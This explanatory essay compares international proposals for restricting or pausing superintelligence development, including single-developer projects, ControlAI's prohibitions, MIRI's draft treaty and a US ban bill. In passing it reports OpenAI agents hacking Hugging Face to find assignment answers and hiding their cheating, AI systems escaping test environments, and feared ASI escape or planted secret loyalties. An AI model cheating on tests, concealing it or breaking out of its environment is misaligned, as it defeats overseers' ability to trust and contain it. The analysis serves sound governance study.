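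*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the simplest version, one secure facility for the whole world. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a draft treaty for "Intelsat for AGI", named after the organisation that countries founded to build and own the global satellite communications system. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) for an American effort he called "the Project".

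| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | The Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any country; the US and China could lead | Nine founders: the US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany; others may buy in | The US, with democratic allies as partners |
| Voting | No rule | By equity, with 52% for the US | None; an American chain of command |
| Model weights | In an isolated, guarded facility | Encrypted and split among the founders | In secure facilities under US control |
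| Benefits | Shared fairly among all signatories | Profits for investors; 10% of equity for all cooperating countries | Peaceful uses for countries that give up their own projects |
| Everyone else's work | No training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Runs above 10²⁷ FLOP only with approval and oversight | American laboratories join; the US tries to outpace rivals |

MAGIC would start with models about as capable as the best existing ones, which in 2023 meant GPT-4, and redesign them until researchers could interpret them and knew their limits. The staff would build a slightly more capable model only after proving the current one safe. If they could not prove it safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. They would work in separate compartments on machines with no internet connection, face prison for leaking secrets, and promise not to take similar jobs afterwards. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest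 basing MAGIC in a neutral location such as Singapore.

Every country could join the ban and share the benefits, but only a few carefully vetted scientists would see the most advanced research. It would be kept secret because even a safety result could be dangerous to publish. Suppose MAGIC found a way to get the same ability from a smaller model, which is easier to understand. Anyone who applied the method to the largest existing models would get a much more powerful system.

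The lack of a voting rule is a serious gap, because MAGIC's whole safety case depends on proof and members need a way to settle disagreements about whether a proof is good enough.

Miotti also founded ControlAI, whose plan *A Narrow Path* has three phases. Countries would first adopt rules meant to keep anyone from building ASI for 20 years, then create international institutions to stop those rules from collapsing, and finally develop the science for powerful AI under human control. The second phase includes a joint laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti describes GUARD as an outlet for countries that might otherwise break the agreement. It would do more advanced research than companies would be allowed to do, under the security rules of a national defence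 programme, and share the results with the signatories once it had proved them safe.

GUARD would aim for "transformative AI", which could automate much of human labour, but would stop short of superintelligence. *A Narrow Path* therefore proposes a pause on superintelligence and a joint laboratory. Only the laboratory could do work that is forbidden to companies but not banned outright. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose a treaty with similar tiers, including a joint laboratory for very high-risk AI and a ban on AI of extreme risk.

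The podcast's host, Gus Docker, asked whether a country like Nigeria would receive the benefits, given that many advances can also do harm. Miotti conceded that even a fully controlled AI for biology could help someone design a pathogen, so GUARD might release some results only to member governments. A country that gave up its own AI ambitions might then be the last to receive the most valuable results.

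One reader of ControlAI's summary suggested that GUARD raise money as companies do, by selling shares and subscriptions. Intelsat for AGI would work roughly this way. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a closer model than the Manhattan Project, which was military, or the physics laboratory CERN, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce.

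The United States would own 52% of the project and the eight other founders 15% between them. All countries in good standing would share 10%, with half divided equally and half by population. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the AI.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions, such as the AI's core values or the release of its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes. The main text also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty omits this condition. Without it, the US could make major decisions alone too, because only countries may vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, and the 10% for cooperating countries carried no votes, the US would hold 52 of the 67 voting shares,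 or 78%. With the founders' condition, the US would always need the agreement of at least five of its eight partners for these decisions.

Two technical safeguards would keep the US from seizing the project after AGI arrived. Six of the nine founders would have to agree to decrypting the weights, and leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches in the data centres, half of which would be in the US. Forethought proposes to split the weights only "if technically feasible". A model needs usable weights while it runs, so the hardware would have to hide them from the people operating it.

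Intelsat for AGI would also speed up AI development. It would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to get far enough ahead that it could stop at dangerous moments. Forethought accepts earlier AGI in exchange for more control over it. The risk is that the project might not use its lead to pause. MAGIC avoids this risk by building up slowly from models already known to be safe.

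China would not be a founder, because Forethought assumes that the US would not accept it as one. The treaty invites China to buy in later and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. Until China joins or accepts the limit on training runs, Intelsat for AGI would remain a project of the US and its allies. Countries that refuse the limit would lose all AI-related trade, which would hurt a small country far more than one that can make its own chips.

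Aschenbrenner's Project does not depend on China's agreement. He thought private laboratories could not keep their secrets from Chinese spies or handle decisions about superintelligence. The government would bring the leading researchers to a secure location, and companies could take part as contractors, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do for the Pentagon. A healthy lead over China would leave time for safety work. Once the US had that lead, it could offer other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they gave up their own attempts to build it.

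The idea has had official support. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It also cites a report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their model weights. This is a good argument for government protection, but it does not show that one project is safer than several protected ones. The paper also warns that a careless national project could be worse than the status quo.

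### The case for building ASI first

Why let anyone build ASI at all? Wood, who prefers an ASI pause, sets out the opposing argument in roughly three premises:

1. A worldwide pause cannot last, because the ability to build ASI will spread.
2. Once enough groups have the ability, some rogue organisation will use it.
3. A carefully picked group, free of rivals and under the scrutiny of leading experts, would build ASI more safely.

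The argument concludes that this group should build ASI before anyone else can.

The trend in algorithms supports the first premise. If the computation needed for a given result keeps falling to a third of its previous level each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. Wood replies that narrow AI could improve monitoring just as quickly. He also expects fewer people to want ASI once they understand its dangers and see what passive AI can provide.

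But the sole developer needs a ban on everyone else, and that ban would erode for the same reasons as a pause. Suppose either one holds for 15 years. A pause succeeds if researchers learn how to make ASI safe in that time, while the sole developer has to learn this and also build ASI. The developer has the better chance only if researchers learn about safety much faster by working on very advanced systems than by studying weaker ones. Amodei's point about how little they could learn from the weak models of 2023 gives some reason to think so. The developer would then have to take risks to learn, and it would be racing to finish before the ban ended, even though it had no rivals.

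The second premise conflates the ability to build ASI with the will to build it. In 2023 the compute researcher Lennart Heim estimated that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could assemble enough compute to train a leading model. The number will grow as chips get cheaper, but a government that expects to lose control of ASI has no reason to build it. Still, one reckless group would be enough for the premise to hold, and the more groups that can build ASI, the harder it is to rule this out.

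Even if the premise is true, building a safe ASI first, say in Singapore, would not by itself prevent somebody from building an unsafe one elsewhere five years later. The first group would have to use its ASI to find and stop other projects, or to defend the world against what they produced. So the argument has an unstated premise, that the sole developer will have and use enough power to police everyone else.

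Arithmetic supports the third premise. If five projects each had an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 41%. A single project would have to be about four times as dangerous as each of the five to match that risk. Whether it would be more or less dangerous than each of them depends on how competition affects safety. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that having several research groups would probably speed up progress on safety, and they would consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories instead of a single site. Forethought adds that teams inside one project can still race each other, and that a merger would also end any competition between companies to raise standards.

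The premise is weakest for a national project. If American politicians merged the laboratories to beat China, they would find it harder to order a halt just before superintelligence was built. A global body that included China would not face that pressure.

### A worldwide ban with one exemption

A single-actor restriction imposes something very like an ASI pause on everybody outside the permitted organisation. To keep MAGIC the only developer, cloud companies would have to refuse any training run above the threshold, and governments would have to check that other governments enforced the rule. Members would later track advanced chips and withhold chips, designs and manufacturing equipment from countries that refused to comply. An ASI pause needs the same measures. *Taking control* (2023), another proposal for MAGIC, explicitly makes the organisation depend on such restrictions, since a global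 cap on compute lets MAGIC do research without being drawn into a race.

Anyone who rejects an ASI pause because the great powers will never agree to one, or because cheating would go undetected, therefore cannot support a truly global single-actor restriction as the realistic alternative. The arguments for a pause also apply to this restriction, including the claim in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that controlling ASI development makes strategic sense because a race is so harmful.

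The exemption gives countries more reason to sign, because they get a voice in the project and a share of what it produces, but it also gives inspectors more work. Any shipment of chips to a huge new training cluster is suspicious under a pause, whereas a single-actor restriction makes one such cluster legal. Inspectors must then make sure that its chips, methods and former staff do not help a secret project elsewhere, and they must also watch the permitted organisation itself. The restriction also requires countries to trust a developer and agree on who should run it, which a pause does not.

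Hausenloy and colleagues point to the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers had a safer substitute for those chemicals. Narrow systems could be the substitute for many uses of AI, and MAGIC would not restrict those used for medical imaging or fraud detection. But no substitute exists for the military and economic lead that a government might expect from ASI. The closest is a share in the joint project, so the rules for dividing votes and benefits matter as much as the ban.

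They also imagine that the restriction would begin with national bans in the US and a few other countries that together oversee most advanced development. During that period, those countries would be stopping without their rivals, so critics of unilateral moratoriums would have a fair point.

### Losing control without a race

A careful team with no competitors could still lose control of what it builds. Wood fears that an emerging ASI might examine and reject the ethical principles people had given it, or escape from a supposedly secure facility. Much weaker systems escaped from test environments in the incidents of 2026.

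The MAGIC proposal addresses this by requiring proof at every step. Miotti points out that engineers already prove properties of some software for military helicopters and nuclear plants, and that they could start with an AI system's most important parts. The comparison is limited because people write a helicopter's software line by line and can state what it should do, whereas a frontier model's behaviour comes from training and is spread over billions of numbers that researchers only partly understand. A requirement such as "does not seek power over people" is also much harder to state precisely than "does not exceed this angle".

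If nobody can produce such proofs, MAGIC would remain stopped indefinitely, and the restriction would become an ASI pause in practice. If the staff thought the ban was eroding, they might accept something less than proof. Despite this objection, the restriction has an advantage over careful development, because a sole developer can stop without a competitor overtaking it. It compares less well with an ASI pause, under which nobody takes the risk. Wood would accept the restriction later, if the science of predicting what AI systems can do makes good progress.

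### One target for thieves

A sole developer's model weights would be a very valuable target for theft. Forethought considers how moving all Western AGI work into one project would affect security. There would be fewer systems to protect, and the government could give the project its best defences. But foreign states would attack harder and perhaps earlier, before those defences were ready. A very large project could also have more staff and buildings to infiltrate than several smaller ones combined. Governments could also protect several projects, or require companies to protect themselves.

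Forethought concludes that the overall effect is unclear. It suggests that a single project's stronger defences would probably keep out criminals and weaker states, but might not reduce the chance of Chinese theft, because China has more skill and the project would give it more motive to steal.

Hausenloy and colleagues find reassurance in the Manhattan Project, which the US military kept secret from 1942 to 1946 although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. MAGIC's compartments and background checks would be stricter for some staff, but its international membership would also give more governments a way to reach the people working there.

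### Concentration of power

Forethought thinks the greatest danger of a single Western project is the power it would give to the people who control it. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of society would get weaker AI, later and at higher prices. It would also work more closely with the US government, which would leave fewer independent centres of power. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to detect a secret loyalty, which is a hidden tendency of an AI system to serve a particular person or group. Someone who controlled the best AI and had planted such a loyalty could attempt a coup and perhaps hold power permanently.

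A single project could be set up with limits on its power. It could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. The law could bar it from lobbying politicians or buying media companies, and require it to publish its risk analyses. Forethought doubts that this would be enough. A company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive, but a monopoly follows such rules only as long as someone can enforce them. Forethought has seen no explanation of what would stop the project from ignoring these limits once it had enormous power.

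Forethought's best guess is that one Western project would be harmful on balance, though it stresses how uncertain this is. Its conclusion depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that regulation will be able to control the worst effects of racing between Western companies. In late 2026 this was still largely a hope, since the White House Accord had no legal force. The second is that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Somebody who thought that risk was 50% could accept the rest of the analysis and still prefer a single project, if it cut the risk substantially.

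The verdict concerns a project that excludes China, so it does not apply directly to Wood's global body. If China joined, centralising Western work would no longer risk provoking it to race harder. However, the concentration of power would be worse, because no competitor would remain. Forethought's 2026 proposal relies on member countries to contain that problem, because each would fear domination by the others and demand checks on the project. This argument is more convincing when members can block decisions than when one of them holds 78% of the votes. A project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate but, in Forethought's view, less feasible. It would also involve more concessions to authoritarian states and a risk of deadlock in the Security Council.

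When Docker raised the danger of authoritarian control, Miotti replied that the world already forbids people to build nuclear weapons in their backyards. He added that once dangerous AI had spread to every house, only far more surveillance could keep people safe. This is a reasonable defence of the ban, but it does not address the power of the laboratory that the ban exempts. Miotti's answer to that concern relies on a credible promise to share GUARD's benefits.

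Forethought also suggests compromises. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then give several companies access to models near the frontier. Alternatively, several developers could continue, but each would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. Competitors could then still watch one another, and the arrangement would be a strict form of careful development under Wood's definitions.

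### Sabotage by rivals

Other governments might act against a national project before they knew how it would use its power. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if a state saw a rival about to gain a decisive lead in AI, it would sabotage the rival's project to protect itself. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each side holds back because it expects any bid for dominance to fail.

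*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the steps a state might take against a rival. The state would first spy on the rival's progress. If it saw a bid for dominance, it could launch cyberattacks, disrupt chip supplies, and eventually fire missiles at data centres and the power plants that supply them.

This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's Project. The larger the advantage the US stood to gain, the stronger China's motive would be to attack before the work was finished, and gathering the work in a few places would make an attack easier. China would hesitate to fire missiles at a nuclear power, but it would hesitate much less to launch a cyberattack that nobody could trace with certainty.

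MAIM is also an unreliable way to keep the peace, because it depends on each side knowing how far the other has got. Progress is harder to see from outside when it comes from better algorithms or from training runs spread over several sites. A government that misjudged a rival's progress could attack a harmless project or discover a dangerous one too late.

A joint body weakens the motive for sabotage because potential attackers would share control of it, but how much depends on who joins. Forethought says some countries could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and even war to push the US from a solo project into an international one. China would have much the same reasons to threaten an Intelsat for AGI if it had not joined.

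Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose making MAIM more stable by keeping AI facilities deliberately vulnerable, perhaps with off-switches under joint control. The forum proposal combines this idea with a body similar to MAGIC. Most frontier compute would sit in a few secure facilities under an international organisation, and every participating country would keep a way to halt dangerous work there. That would limit the organisation's power and give its members less reason to attack it. But a government could also use its switch to extract concessions, and a thief or hostile AI that gained control of a switch could stop the project when the world needed its help. The members would also have to secure the facilities against outsiders while keeping them easy for one another to shut down, and intruders may be able to exploit the same vulnerabilities.

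## An international pause on steps toward superintelligence

An ASI pause applies to every organisation, and the central task is to decide which steps to forbid. If the list is too short, somebody could reach ASI without breaking the rules, but if it is too long, it stops useful work and in effect becomes a pause on all new AI.

A law that banned only the building of ASI would not be enough, because once someone had built it, nobody might be able to enforce the law. The pause also has to cover earlier steps, which officials can recognise while there is still time to intervene. Most proposals define these steps by the compute used in training, the abilities of the finished model, or the type of research.

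### Three ways to draw the line

A compute limit forbids training runs that use more than a certain number of FLOP. A great advantage is that developers and inspectors can both calculate a run's compute before training starts. But the limit also wrongly forbids large models with narrow purposes. If it were 10²⁴ FLOP, a company could not use twice that to train a model that only steers cars.

A compute limit also does not account for gains in efficiency. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). After another invention of that size, a legal training run of 10²⁴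 FLOP would achieve as much as one of 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP does now. That is more than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for R1, one of the strong models of 2025.

Legal researchers call this kind of failure the "governance misspecification problem" in work listed with LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*. It occurs when a rule relies on a proxy for what its drafters care about, and careless drafting or new technology breaks the link between the two. The plan *Keep the Future Human* would let an international agency adjust the compute limit to compensate for better algorithms, but this works only if the agency learns about a better algorithm before somebody uses it.

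A capability limit forbids AI with abilities that people fear. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) lists as examples AI that can copy itself unaided, do a large share of today's mental work, or carry out cyberattacks above a certain level. A ban on cyberattack abilities would wrongly forbid a program that a bank uses to test its own network, because finding a weakness takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair or exploit it.

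A capability limit also misses any ability that nobody has noticed. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the more than a thousand OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were looking for answers to an assignment in a safety exercise and tried to hide their cheating. A ban on AI that can break out of its environment would have covered these agents, but officials can enforce such a ban only once they know about the ability, and in this case they would have learned of it from the breakout. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they propose limiting compute instead because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

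A research limit forbids certain kinds of work, above all the use of AI to improve AI. *A Narrow Path* would bar AI from playing a major role in such work but would still let it write trivial functions or correct typos. *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024) argues that any boundary between major and minor help will be either too strict to put into practice or too weak to matter. For example, if a programmer asked an AI assistant to write code that tries out different training settings, a strict official could call this routine chore a major contribution.

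A ban on new training methods would also miss improvements that involve no training. Scher and colleagues exclude prompting (how people word their requests to a model) from their definition of the methods used to create frontier models, but they acknowledge that new ways of prompting could make an old model perform much better.

### ControlAI's prohibitions and licences

*A Narrow Path* combines all three kinds of limit. Countries would adopt its first phase immediately. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a short brief for governments, lists four prohibitions:

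1. *No superintelligent AI.* A system may not surpass human intelligence in general tasks.
2. *No unbounded AI.* Nobody may develop or deploy a system without a safety case, which is a robust argument that the system will not use its dangerous capabilities.
3. *No breakout.* A system must not be able to escape its designated environment or reach outside networks. The regulator can forbid even authorised access if it considers the extent unsafe.
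4. *No AI improving AI.* A system may not improve or develop other AI systems, particularly ones that people did not write directly.

The prohibitions apply to models of any size. A regulator could punish a breach by withdrawing the developer's licences, deleting its systems or seeking criminal charges.

The plan also requires three kinds of licence. A developer needs a training licence for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and must present plans for reducing risk and shutting the system down. Data centres and cloud companies need a compute licence if they operate above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, roughly the speed of 100 Nvidia H100 chips. They must track their hardware and know who their customers are. Anyone who builds on a licensed model needs an application licence, which the regulator grants automatically if the new product is not significantly more capable.

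The two numbers are well matched, because a data centre just below the compute limit would have to run at full speed for more than three years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. But the number of models above that level is growing quickly. Developers had trained about 30 by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The prohibitions would presumably reduce that number, but a regulator might still have to judge dozens of safety plans a year.

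The ban on AI improving AI is the most disputed part of the plan. The *Critique* accepts the bans on breakout and unbounded AI as reasonable, and perhaps also the limit on general intelligence. It objects that laboratories would fight the ban on AI improving AI especially hard, because that ban interferes with their basic work. It also treats the fear of runaway self-improvement as controversial, which was fair in 2024. That fear is harder to dismiss now that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. But the ban's boundary is also harder to draw, because much more of the work would fall near it.

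*A Narrow Path* replies that the rule covers only "found systems", which developers produce by mathematical optimisation instead of writing the code themselves. An AI assistant could therefore still improve an ordinary accounting program. This limit is useful but does not settle the hard cases, because every frontier model is a found system.

The prohibition on breakout could have a more immediate effect, because it could lead to the removal of existing AI. A strict regulator might decide that the models in the Hugging Face incident already violate it and order OpenAI to delete them.

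The brief addresses national regulators. If one country adopted the plan alone, its companies would obey the prohibitions while foreign rivals continued. The plan becomes an ASI pause only when enough countries adopt the same rules and extend them to everyone else. That is the purpose of its second phase.

### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's researchers believe that anyone who builds ASI with present methods will probably cause human extinction. In November 2025 the institute's Technical Governance Team published its draft treaty, which would stop AI progress much earlier than ControlAI's plan. It uses three compute thresholds:

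| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports the code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from special exceptions |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

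A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster that could stay outside monitored facilities. At the same speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about two years. The ban begins below the scale of many good 2025 models, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows where the danger starts and because algorithms will probably improve before any treaty takes effect. The separate limit on further training applies to the 50 to 100 models that had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download the weights of many of these models, so a treaty could stop people from making large changes to them but not from using them.

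The draft also restricts research, because a limit on compute alone would weaken every year. If the computation needed for a given result keeps falling to a third each year, then after four years a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ today. The restrictions cover four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train;
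- ways to spread training over many places, outside monitored facilities, or to evade the compute limits;
- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international body would decide which of this research to forbid outright and which to allow under supervision. Countries would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing forbidden research. The ban on publishing would raise a constitutional problem in the United States, where courts presume that the government may not block publication unless it can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear secrets, which American law restricts from the moment somebody produces them. In 1979 the government tried to stop a publication from revealing how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

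Under the pause, people could still use existing models, including ChatGPT, and researchers could still build AI for medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and specific kinds of robot. The international body could also authorise runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes such as self-driving cars, medicine and safety testing.

The draft treaty lets people keep using existing models, which may now be its greatest weakness. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop AI development before AI could automate AI research. They judged that the models of August 2025 were probably not capable enough to speed up the creation of ASI much just by running. They warned that if developers trained a model that was capable enough before the treaty, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would need more invasive measures. If Amodei is right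 that recursive self-improvement has already begun, the treaty would allow some of the systems it was meant to prevent to keep running, and governments would need to add limits on use before they could rely on it.

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with only the United States and China as members at first. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, including updating the thresholds, the approved techniques and the boundaries of restricted research. In an emergency, its director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

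Each Council member has a veto, so neither country could loosen or tighten the limits alone. If algorithms improved despite the research ban, a deadlock would weaken the treaty, because the same compute limit would allow more and more capable models.

Other countries could suggest changes to the treaty but would have no vote. A laboratory in Paris that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP would need permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector, while France would have no such power over American or Chinese laboratories. The draft lets the Council admit more members, and some countries would probably demand membership before they signed.

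The treaty would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, but they leave them out of the treaty's articles:

- researchers have solved alignment problems successfully for years;
- experts agree that their methods for aligning ASI work;
- strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous AI;
- a single, globally monitored project is ready to develop AI with caution.

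Governments might add other conditions, such as a solution to mass unemployment. Because of the condition about a single project, MIRI's pause could end in something like a single-actor restriction.

A country could leave earlier if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. It would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government that left to build ASI would therefore lose the means to do so, if it honoured these terms.

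### When a ban could end

The best-known conditions for lifting a ban are in the Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025. It calls for a ban until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. It does not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) names supporters of the Statement from opposite sides of American politics, including Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

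For the scientific condition, Finke considers a council of safety experts appointed by the participating countries. The countries could ask the council for one overall estimate, such as the chance that unrestricted AI would cause human extinction within 25 years. But a government might worry more than the council about unemployment, or be willing to take a larger risk, so few governments would sign a treaty that handed such a decision to scientists.

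The council could instead judge progress on narrower problems. It might ask for mathematical proof that a class of useful AI systems meets certain safety requirements, for a system that withstands determined attacks, or for a complete explanation of how a model produces its outputs. Even these tests can lead the council to think a system is much safer than it is. Finke describes a project in which well-rewarded testers attacked an AI system for a total of 3,000 hours. They often succeeded, but none produced harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

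There is no consensus yet. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at everything. Many respondents would have to change their minds for a consensus to form.

The pause itself would make this harder, because it would forbid the systems that scientists most need to study and leave them to judge ASI from experience with much weaker AI. MIRI wants to see a record of success lasting several years, but its researchers also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very advanced systems. If so, even a perfect record with weak systems would be little evidence that ASI is safe. A mathematical proof of safety could avoid this problem, though Finke notes that many AI developers treat provable safety as out of reach. So researchers can probably meet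 the scientific condition only if they find a theory that reliably predicts how stronger systems will behave, and without such a theory a temporary ban would in effect be permanent.

Public consent is easier to measure in some countries than in others. Finke finds polling on limits to AI in the United States and Britain but little in most of the world. A democracy could hold a referendum, but a vote in an authoritarian state would be weak evidence of what people there think. The Statement also does not specify how many countries must agree. Support could appear quickly if people saw large benefits from AI and trusted the experts. But scientific agreement does not guarantee public support. Scientists broadly agree that approved genetically modified foods are safe to eat, yet many people oppose them.

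Both conditions would come under pressure. Finke expects companies with money at stake to try to satisfy the wording of any condition, whether or not they fulfill its purpose. Opponents of AI might also try to keep a ban that had become unnecessary.

None of the arms control and environmental agreements that Finke examined lists specific conditions under which the whole treaty lapses, so Finke recommends that countries limit training compute for five years and create an organisation to propose such conditions in that time. If countries could not agree on conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. Any country could leave with four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose four months because that was the fastest anyone had built a frontier data centre, so participants would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

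Finke's plan requires less of governments than MIRI's, but it offers much less protection. A deadlock would end Finke's agreement but leave MIRI's in force. Finke also assumes a limit on compute alone and accepts that AI would keep improving. At the rate of algorithmic progress that MIRI uses, the same compute would be 243 times as effective after five years.

### A permanent ban in one country

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026 is hard to place in Wood's classification. It would ban ASI permanently, but only in the United States. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and developers would then need federal approval to deploy such systems. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that offenders could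 face up to 20 years in prison and that companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

The bill is not an ASI pause in Wood's sense, because it doesn't bind other countries or set a condition for lifting the ban. Its approval system resembles the strictest form of careful development, with a permanent upper limit. However, the bill would commit the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent ASI anywhere in the world.

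Until other countries joined the ban, their companies could catch up with American ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might do so about six months into an American pause. A domestic ban could still help negotiations by showing that the United States was serious. But it could also weaken them, since China might see no need to offer anything in return for restraint the United States had already promised.

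The definition of ASI may cause more trouble than the word "permanently". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A system that only matches people is AGI by most definitions. Some lawyers might argue that today's frontier models already qualify as ASI, which matters because the new department would supervise the destruction of ASI. The summary also includes any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This criterion is closer to the danger, but nobody could safely test for it.

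MIRI's draft solves this more neatly by presuming that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build ASI, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Prosecutors would only have to prove how much compute the developer used.

A permanent ban would suit people who think nobody will ever be able to control ASI. For everyone else, it would remove a reason to work on controlling ASI, since success would not change the law. A later Congress could repeal the ban, just as the United States and China could amend MIRI's treaty. But if the law sets no conditions for lifting the ban, researchers will have no standard to meet and other countries will not know when American policy might change.

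Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." The bill had little chance of passing in the Republican Congress of the time.

### Miotti's case for a treaty

On the day Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, TIME published *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, an essay by Andrea Miotti of ControlAI. Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". He had made the case at greater length in June in the online magazine Persuasion.

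In the June essay, Miotti argues that ASI would be an agent with its own objectives, whereas even nuclear weapons are tools that people control. Developers do not know how to control such an agent, because they grow AI systems from data and understand little of what happens inside them. He cites Amodei's estimate that researchers understand perhaps 3%. Even if one scientist solved the problem, another company or country could still build ASI without the solution. Miotti therefore wants the United States to ban ASI at home and then negotiate an international ban, and to do so soon, while developers still need enormous data centres and chips from a few suppliers. In a few years, better algorithms and smaller chips could make a ban impossible to monitor.

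The point about the brilliant scientist is his most persuasive, because it applies even if alignment is fairly easy. It also makes a ban harder to lift. If a careless developer could ignore a known solution, governments would need both scientific agreement that ASI can be safe and a way to make everyone use the safe method. This may be why MIRI wants a single monitored project before its pause ends.

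Miotti's comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker. He notes that sceptics also doubted nuclear non-proliferation, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But several countries built them in that time, some after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, and the world survived because they did not fire them. If ASI acts on its own objectives, as Miotti believes, a treaty that allowed even one country to build it would have failed. Scher and colleagues recognise this, and their treaty includes a duty to help, or at least not to obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop ASI in countries outside it.

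He also argues that no country has an interest in building a technology that could overpower its own security forces. That is true if nobody can control ASI. But a government that expected to control it might see an enormous advantage in building it, so the treaty depends on persuading leaders that they could not control it.

### What passive AI could deliver

People lose less from a pause if they can get most of what they want from AI without ASI, and Wood believes they can. He regards this claim as one of the two most important parts of his case for an agreement, and expects much backsliding if governments do not accept it.

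AlphaFold's success in predicting protein shapes gives this belief some support. ControlAI and MIRI would both let scientists build other narrow systems like it. Under MIRI's draft, people could also keep using existing frontier models.

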